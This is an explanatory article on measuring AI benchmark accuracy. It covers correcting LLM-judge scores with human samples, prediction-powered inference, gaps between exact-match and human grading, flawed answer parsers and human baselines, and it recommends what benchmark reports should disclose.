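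To compare two systems, researchers should grade their answers to the same questions, so that hard questions count against both. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit on six sets of human-graded machine translations. Using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of grades, so reaching the same precision takes more grades by the same percentage.

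It is usually also better to grade more answers once than fewer answers several times. In Chaganty and colleagues' data, the variance from real differences between answers was 0.15, and the variance from disagreement between graders was 0.14. Suppose there is money for 600 grades:

- One grade for each of 600 answers gives a variance of (0.15 + 0.14)/600, or a standard error of 2.2 points.
- Three grades for each of 200 answers give (0.15 + 0.14/3)/200, or 3.1 points.

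Grading new answers reduces both the noise from graders and the noise from which answers are sampled, while grading the same answer again reduces only the noise from graders. Several people should still share the work to even out differences in leniency, and some answers need two grades so that researchers can measure agreement.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

An automatic grader can score every answer cheaply, and a human-graded sample can reveal how often it is wrong. The share of correct answers that it accepts (s in the previous section) is its sensitivity, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (1 − f) is its specificity. Solving the earlier equation, automatic score = s·h + f·(1 − h), for the human-graded accuracy h gives the correction, in which "observed" is the automatic score:

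h = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

We can try the formula on the audit of *VisualNeedle*, the benchmark of crowded images. Over all six runs, the grader's sensitivity was 0.996 and its specificity was 0.939. The third column below shows the result of applying these shared rates to each run's automatic score.

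| Run | Automatic score | Corrected score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0 | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | 43.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.3 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional run | 53.0 | 50.2 | 53.0 |

The correction brings five runs to within about a point of the human score but makes the sixth worse. In that run, the grader accepted only 2% of the wrong answers, compared with 6% to 8% in the others, and made all three of the audit's false rejections. The difference may be due to chance, since the main run of the same model resembles the rest. The test is also generous, because the error rates came from the same answers the formula corrected.

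### When shared error rates mislead

The table assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for every system. This assumption lets researchers measure the rates once and reuse them, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can be badly wrong.

Fiedler's analysis centres on the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. The correction divides any error in the assumed rates by J. For *VisualNeedle*, J is 0.94, so the division barely matters. But when Mistral Large graded biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, low enough to magnify an error about elevenfold.

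If two systems share the same rates, their corrected scores differ by the difference in their raw scores divided by J. The correction therefore widens the lead but can't change which system is ahead. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, Mistral Large's raw grades put one model 4.6 points ahead when it was actually 0.3 points behind. J was between 0.40 and 0.52 there, so a shared correction would widen that false lead to between 9 and 12 points. In biology, Fiedler found a shared correction that gave the wrong winner with high apparent confidence.

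Measuring the rates separately for each system avoids this but takes more human grades. Researchers also need some grades for each system to check whether using the same rates across systems is justified.

The correction can also cost more than it saves if the LLM grader is poor. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they find that about 200 human-graded answers can give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed score in their example is 30%, which corrects to an accuracy of zero, so the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

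A more typical observed score of 50% corresponds to a true accuracy of 33%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a 10-point interval then requires about 880 human grades if they are split evenly between correct and wrong answers, or about 700 with the best split. Grading a random sample without the automatic grader would require only about 340.

### Correcting a score with a sample of differences

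Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the estimate is

mean automatic grade over all answers + mean of (human grade − automatic grade) over the sample

Each grade is 1 or 0, so the difference is −1 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0 when the two grades agree. For example, the automatic score for the 1,800 *VisualNeedle* answers was 47.3%. If people graded 200 of them and overturned seven acceptances and no rejections, the mean difference would be −7/200, or −3.5 points, and the estimate would be 43.8%. The score when people graded all 1,800 was 44.1%.

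The sample saves work because the differences between human and automatic grades vary less than the human grades do. In the full audit, 61 differences were −1, three were 1 and the other 1,736 were 0, for a variance of 0.035. The human grades have a variance of 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.246. Correcting the automatic score takes about a seventh as many human grades as estimating the score from human grades alone, for the same precision. For a large set of similar answers, a margin of 3 points would take about 150 grades instead of 1,050.

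Exact match can also serve as the automatic grader, and it helps with some systems. For DPR, 12.9% of all answers were rejected by exact match but accepted by people. If exact match accepted no wrong answers, as Kamalloo and colleagues' scoring assumes, the differences between the human and exact-match grades have a variance of 0.129 × 0.871, or 0.112. DPR's human grades have a variance of 0.242, so using exact match with a correction takes about half as many human grades for the same precision. For InstructGPT without examples, the differences have a variance of 0.242 and the human grades only 0.204, so using exact match makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

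Researchers can prevent this loss by multiplying the automatic grade by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the automatic grader. Gao and colleagues give the best weight, which depends on how closely human and automatic grades vary together. When far more answers lack human grades than have them, this weight saves a share of the human grades roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two kinds of grade.

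| Answers and automatic grader | Grades saved, plain correction | Grades saved, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| *VisualNeedle*, exact match then Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 87% |
| DPR, exact match | 54% | 59% |
| InstructGPT with examples, exact match | none (33% more needed) | 16% |
| InstructGPT without examples, exact match | none (19% more needed) | 6% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between LLM and human grades, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no grades. At that level, each human grade is worth about one and a half human grades used alone.

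Researchers can reduce the number of grades they need further by choosing which answers to grade. In the *VisualNeedle* audit, people overturned 7.2% of the acceptances but only 0.3% of the rejections, so grading rejected answers rarely uncovers an error. If researchers drew four-fifths of their sample from accepted answers and then weighted the two groups by their true sizes, the variance would fall from 0.035 to 0.023, which would cut the grades needed by another third. They would first need to grade a small pilot sample to find where the errors are.

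### Why the savings were small in 2018

Chaganty and colleagues tested an early form of this method, and it reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% across question answering and summarisation because the metrics of the time matched human grades too poorly. On MS MARCO, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human grades was only 0.31 for one typical system. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L below 0.5.

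Noise in the human grades also limited the savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the metric and the average verdict of many graders, and let γ be the variance from disagreement between graders divided by the variance from real differences between answers. Chaganty and colleagues show that the method reduces the number of grades needed by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

On MS MARCO, γ was 0.95, so even a perfect metric, with ρ equal to 1, would reduce the grading work by a factor of only 1.95/0.95, or about two. This is because an automatic grader can predict what graders would say on average, but not how a particular grader will judge a disputed answer. Clearer instructions therefore save money both by making the grades less noisy and by letting a good automatic grader replace more of them.

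The sevenfold saving for *VisualNeedle* assumes the human verdicts are final and so ignores this noise. The saving is realistic if graders rarely disagree, which is likely for short answers with a clear reference, but too optimistic for long or ambiguous answers.

### Tests and limits of the corrections

Gao and colleagues tested this on the machine-translation data, where people had already graded every output. They repeatedly hid most of the human grades, estimated the difference between two systems and compared the estimate with the true value. When they used only GEMBA, a language-model metric, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true value only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human grades alone. The method doesn't depend on the task, so the same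 should hold for question answering, but the number of human grades saved will differ.

In Fiedler's simulations, where graders marked answers correct or incorrect, prediction-powered inference also stayed close to 95% even with poor graders, but the error-rate formula with shared rates did not. When the grader's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the formula's estimates were worse than the uncorrected scores.

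Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the answers it is correcting. The native speakers' grades in *CulturalRiddles* would not qualify as they stand, because they covered the most common answers first, and a grader may make different errors on rare ones. Grades of another system's answers don't qualify either. The *VisualNeedle* grader, for example, would overstate a very strong system's score by 0.3 points and a very weak one's by 5.4, so subtracting 0.3 points from the weak system's score would still leave it 5.1 points too high.

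The error-rate formula handles that case correctly if the grader misjudges correct answers at the same rate for both systems, and wrong answers at the same rate for both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Prediction-powered inference is safer when the human grades come from the system under test. When they come from elsewhere, only the error-rate formula can work, and its assumption about the grader roughly held on *VisualNeedle* but not on MMLU-Pro biology.

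Very small samples are risky under either method. The *VisualNeedle* grader was wrong on 3.6% of answers, so a random sample of 50 has about a 16% chance of containing no errors. Both the estimated correction and its apparent uncertainty would then be zero. Even the 150 grades that should give a 3-point margin would include only about five errors. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test gave too many false positives when there were few graded examples. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to estimate how large a lead could arise by chance alone.

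No correction can remove a bias in the human grades. If graders are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high by the same amount, even though its margin of error is narrow. This matters most where correctness depends on expert judgment. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing people with a model for well-defined, low-stakes tasks, but keeps expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

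## What does a large gap say about the benchmark?

A large gap between automatic and human scores makes a benchmark's score unreliable for some purposes but not all. When InstructGPT was prompted without examples, for instance, its exact-match score was a very poor guide to how many questions it could answer. Apart from the portion due to ambiguous questions, a gap points to problems with the metric or the reference answers. It doesn't show that the questions are bad, since both scores come from the same questions.

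This is an issue of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as how far a benchmark's score is evidence for a claim about the ability it is supposed to measure. The same score can support some claims well and others poorly.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Exact match was the most common metric, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the sole metric in 40.7%, while only 13.0% used human ratings. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity. Many of these benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, where exact match only checks a letter, so most of them probably don't have gaps like those on Natural Questions.

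### Which claims does a gap harm?

The full grading gap affects a claim about how well one system performs, but only the difference between two systems' gaps affects a comparison of them. The table lists five kinds of claim, roughly from most to least affected.

| Kind of claim | Example | By exact match | Under human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | Share of Natural Questions that InstructGPT answers without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
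| Comparison with people | Luke's lead over a crowdworker on SQuAD | 9.5 points | about 3 points (estimated below) |
| Comparison between kinds of system | InstructGPT with examples against DPR | 12 points behind | 17 points ahead |
| Progress over time | Gain from BiDAF (2016) to Luke (2020) on SQuAD | 18.1 points | 13.5 points |
| Comparison between similar systems | FB system's lead over Soseki in EfficientQA | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

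A claim about how accurate a system is can be wrong even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the score also depends on how the test collects answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about events that the BBC had reported within the previous day. The best four were right more than 90% of the time on five-option multiple-choice questions. In a one-day follow-up, the best systems' scores fell by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words, so the figure of over 90% applies only when a chatbot can see the options.

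Claims about progress are less affected by the gap as long as the systems answer in the same style. On SQuAD, the gap between exact match and human grading shrank from 11.6 points to 7.0 as systems improved, so exact match exaggerated the gain in points by about a third. It understated the reduction in errors, however, since Luke made 64% fewer errors than BiDAF by exact match but 81% fewer under human grading. Comparisons are distorted far more when the answer style changes. Replacing DPR with InstructGPT, prompted without examples, would have looked like a fall of 33 points on Natural Questions, although human-graded accuracy rose by 13.

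### Human baselines have a gap too

Papers often compare a system's score with a human baseline, the score people get on the same questions. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, this baseline comes from matching one person's answers against other people's. A correct human answer can fail to match for the same reasons a system's can, so the baseline understates how often people are right.

Human workers on SQuAD scored 77.0 by exact match on the test set, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report a score of 80.3 on the development set. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that the best systems had by then passed the human baseline by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. They argue that the SQuAD baseline probably underestimates human performance.

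Nobody in these studies graded the people's mismatched answers, but the identity from the first section gives an idea of what would happen. If graders accepted 68% of them, the rate for Luke, the workers' 80.3 would rise to about 93.7. Luke's human-graded score was 96.8, so its lead would fall from 9.5 points to about 3. If graders accepted 84%, people and Luke would tie. (The two scores come from slightly different versions of the dataset.)

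The comparison was uneven in other ways. A system could match any of a question's three or more reference answers, but a worker's answer was itself one of the references, so it could match only the others, sometimes as few as two. Systems also trained on tens of thousands of workers' answers and could learn where workers usually start and stop a phrase. The workers were paid $9 an hour and had about 24 seconds per question.

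Natural Questions has a similar problem. Its official F1 score is based on exact matches, not word overlap. If at least two of the five annotators marked an answer, the system has to give an answer identical to one of theirs, and otherwise it has to decline. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct by this rule, and recall is the share of answerable questions it answers correctly.

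| Short answers on Natural Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Twenty annotators' answers combined | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Experts accepted 84% of individual annotators' short answers, including the debatable ones, so the single annotator's precision of 63.4 understates correctness by about 20 points. The second row is for Kwiatkowski and colleagues' "super-annotator", which gives the most popular answer among 20 people, or no answer if too few marked one. Combining answers this way raised F1 by 18 points, although the individual annotators knew no more than before.

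Kwiatkowski and colleagues warned that a model could beat a single annotator on this measure by learning which answers people tend to choose. *RikiNet* (2020) reported the first single model to beat a single annotator on both long and short answers. Its lead on short answers was 0.4 points, 57.9 to 57.5. That lead is too small to show that the model was better, because the model was scored on the full test set and the annotator on a separate sample of a few hundred questions. The model also scored 18 points below the combined annotators.

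These results show that the systems were better than one person at predicting what other people would mark, which is a real ability but different from understanding the text better than people do. It would also be a mistake to have people grade only the system's answers and compare the result with the old human baseline, which would put Luke 16 points ahead of people on SQuAD. A fair comparison needs the same grader for systems and people, as in the EfficientQA trivia match.

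### An audit of multiple-choice graders

Multiple-choice questions should avoid most of these problems when the model answers with only a letter. If it writes a sentence instead, the scoring program has to work out which option the sentence refers to. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines how eight published benchmarks with questions about images handle this.

A scoring program looks for a letter in the response and applies a fallback rule if it finds none. Three of the benchmarks choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response. Two choose an option at random, one defaults to "yes", one first uses a language model to extract the answer, and one marks the response wrong. None of the papers reports how much the rule affects its scores.

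For example, in MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts, a model was asked whether a part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The scoring program marked this correct because it shared more characters with "Yes" than with "No".

Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and scored the same stored responses with the benchmarks' official code, changing only the fallback rule for responses without a letter. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral 12B scored 0.656 with the closest-spelling rule and 0.444 when those responses counted as wrong, a spread of 21 points. Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.741 and 0.522 under the same two rules. The other three models nearly always gave a letter, and their scores didn't change.

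To check which rule was more accurate, people read 130 of the MMAD responses without seeing the correct answers or the program's grades. In 110 of these, the parser had found no letter. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of the 110, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. The rule that marked all 110 wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words. If those 110 are typical, Pixtral should have received about 5 of the 21 disputed points and Llama about 6 of its 22.

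The largest change came from the parser on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It accepts only the exact form "The answer is X." with a letter in place of X. Llama usually put the letter in brackets, as in "The answer is (B)." Its score on identical stored responses depends on what the program accepts and what it does with the rest:

| Accepted forms | All other responses | Llama's score |
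|---|---|---|
| Without brackets | Wrong | 0.145 |
| Without brackets (official rule) | Random option | 0.448 |
| With or without brackets | Wrong | 0.743 |
| With or without brackets | Random option | about 0.80 |

The first score is the official one minus the 0.303 that Hasan and Lwowski attribute to random guessing. Two-thirds of Llama's official score therefore came from guesses the program made for it, mostly in place of answers the model had given.

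Despite these swings, changing only the fallback rule did not robustly change the ranking of the five models. The strongest model generally stayed first. A different one led on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, when unparsed responses counted as wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Changing the parser had more effect: accepting brackets on ScienceQA moved Llama from last place to fourth. A ranking can therefore stay the same when scores are off by 20 points, but it won't always.

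The audit covers small models, and outside MMAD and ScienceQA the fallback rule usually changed scores by 1 to 5 points. More capable models' scores may also depend on how the answer is extracted. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, always gave a letter on MMAD but often repeated the options before choosing one. Of the 13 versions of MMAD's scoring program, 11 use the last letter in the response, which gave the model a score of 0.784, and 2 use the first, which gave it 0.689.

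### When a biased score becomes someone else's data

Researchers also use automatic grades to test other tools, so errors in the grades can carry over into those tests. For example, without using the reference answer, a hallucination detector estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L to decide. They count an answer as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference is below a cut-off such as 0.3.

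Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors with ROUGE-L labels and again with labels from GPT-4o mini. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen wrong answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. These are the results for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-open:

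| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Every detector scores lower with the second set of labels, and the best detector changes from eRank to semantic entropy. Perplexity's score falls by 27 points, or 31% of the original score. Janiak and colleagues report this fall as 45.9% because they divide by the lower score. The pattern is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the other model they tested, where some detectors scored higher with GPT-4o mini's labels.

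Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so a detector that only responds to length will match its labels. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, repeating the content of Mistral's answers raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition did not change whether the answers were correct.

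Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, which the researchers had chosen to include many disagreements between the two graders. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini labelled as hallucinations. The second column of the table is therefore better evidence than the first, but it is also imperfect.

Even a strong model grader can apply the wrong test. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave graders two kinds of prompt. One counted anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination, while the other counted only contradictions or false claims. GPT-5.4 rejected 99% of 300 answers from Mistral 7B with the first prompt and 59% with the second, while a person rejected 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the human figure with either prompt,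 so graders can also interpret the same instructions differently.

### The case for exact match

One advantage of exact match is its low cost. A team that tests a model hundreds of times during training can use it to score every version for almost nothing, and if the model's style stays the same, the scores will usually show whether the model is improving. But small model graders are now cheap enough for most final evaluations, so cost is a weak reason to publish only an exact-match score.

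A scoring program also gives the same responses the same score every time, so results are reproducible as long as everyone uses the same program. MMAD's 13 scoring programs are each perfectly consistent, yet they produce two scores 9.5 points apart. A small open-weight model grader with fixed settings offers much of the same reproducibility.

Supporters can also point out that a string either matches or doesn't, so no grader can be lenient. This is useful in a competition, where contestants have an interest in the result. But string matching still depends on the judgement of the annotators who chose which answers to record, and contestants can dispute those choices.

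Exact match also rewards short answers in the required form. This is justified if the form is part of the task, for example when another program will read the answer and fail on anything else, and if the prompt makes the form clear. MMAD's instructions ask for a letter, and the models that followed them got the same score under every fallback rule. Rewarding form is not justified when the score is meant to measure knowledge, because "The answer is (B)." shows as much knowledge of science as the same answer without the brackets. For claims about knowledge, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of format requirements separately.

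The strongest argument for a benchmark with a large gap is that comparisons between systems can hold even when the scores themselves shift. They largely held for the search-based systems on Natural Questions and when MMAD's fallback rule changed. The argument fails for systems that write in different styles or have nearly equal scores.

Exact match is also useful as a lower limit because it seldom accepts a wrong answer if the references are sound. A system that scores 50% can probably answer at least half of the questions. The score is no longer a lower limit if a program fills in missing answers by guessing, as happened with Llama's ScienceQA score.

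### A small gap can also mislead

A small gap doesn't prove that a score is valid, because false rejections and false acceptances can cancel out. Valjakka and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to grade 300 answers from Llama 3 8B. It wrongly rejected 50 answers and wrongly accepted 51, so its score differed from the human one by only about 0.3 points, although a third of its verdicts were wrong.

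The scores matched partly because the researchers had set BERTScore's cut-off using human grades of other answers from the same model. When they repeated the procedure for Gemma 2 9B, the score was 12 points too low. A gap near zero on one system is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on the next, unless the metric also grades individual answers correctly.

Human graders can also repeat mistakes in the reference answers. If they trust a faulty reference answer, such as one based on AusClinBench's outdated treatment rule, they will agree with exact match. Only graders who check the facts themselves can expose the error.

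A gap can also be small because the model was trained on the answers. Bean and colleagues warn that test questions often end up in training data. A model that has memorised the reference answers will reproduce their exact wording, so human grading will add little to its score. The score is then accurate for those questions but is weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

Agreement with human graders is therefore only one part of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The detector results based on ROUGE-L fail the second check because they partly measured sensitivity to length.

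### What should a benchmark report disclose?

Readers can't tell which claims a score supports unless they know how the grader worked. The studies above suggest that a benchmark report should include:

- **The standard for a correct answer.** The report should say whether extra true details are allowed, how graders treat ambiguous questions, and whether answers must agree with the reference or simply be true.
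- **The exact grader.** For a program, this means the version, the forms it accepts and what it does when it can't find an answer. For a model, it means the version, settings and full prompt.
- **How often the fallback rule applied.** Hasan and Lwowski also recommend publishing scores under at least two rules, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.
- **The reference answers.** Readers need to know how many there are per question, who wrote them and whether anyone checked them.
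- **A comparison with human grades.** It should cover every kind of system in the results and give false acceptances and false rejections separately.
- **How the human baseline was graded.** If people's answers had fewer references to match or a stricter grader than the systems' answers, the report should say so.
- **The uncertainty in the scores.** Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

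Some reports already do much of this. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, names the three language models that graded its answers, averages their verdicts, and gives the full prompts. It also compares both the model graders and rule-based extraction with human judgments.

Publishing the systems' raw responses would help most, because other researchers could then regrade them by a different standard. Hasan and Lwowski could measure the effect of each scoring rule only because they had stored every response. They estimate that checking a sample by hand takes about one person-day per benchmark.
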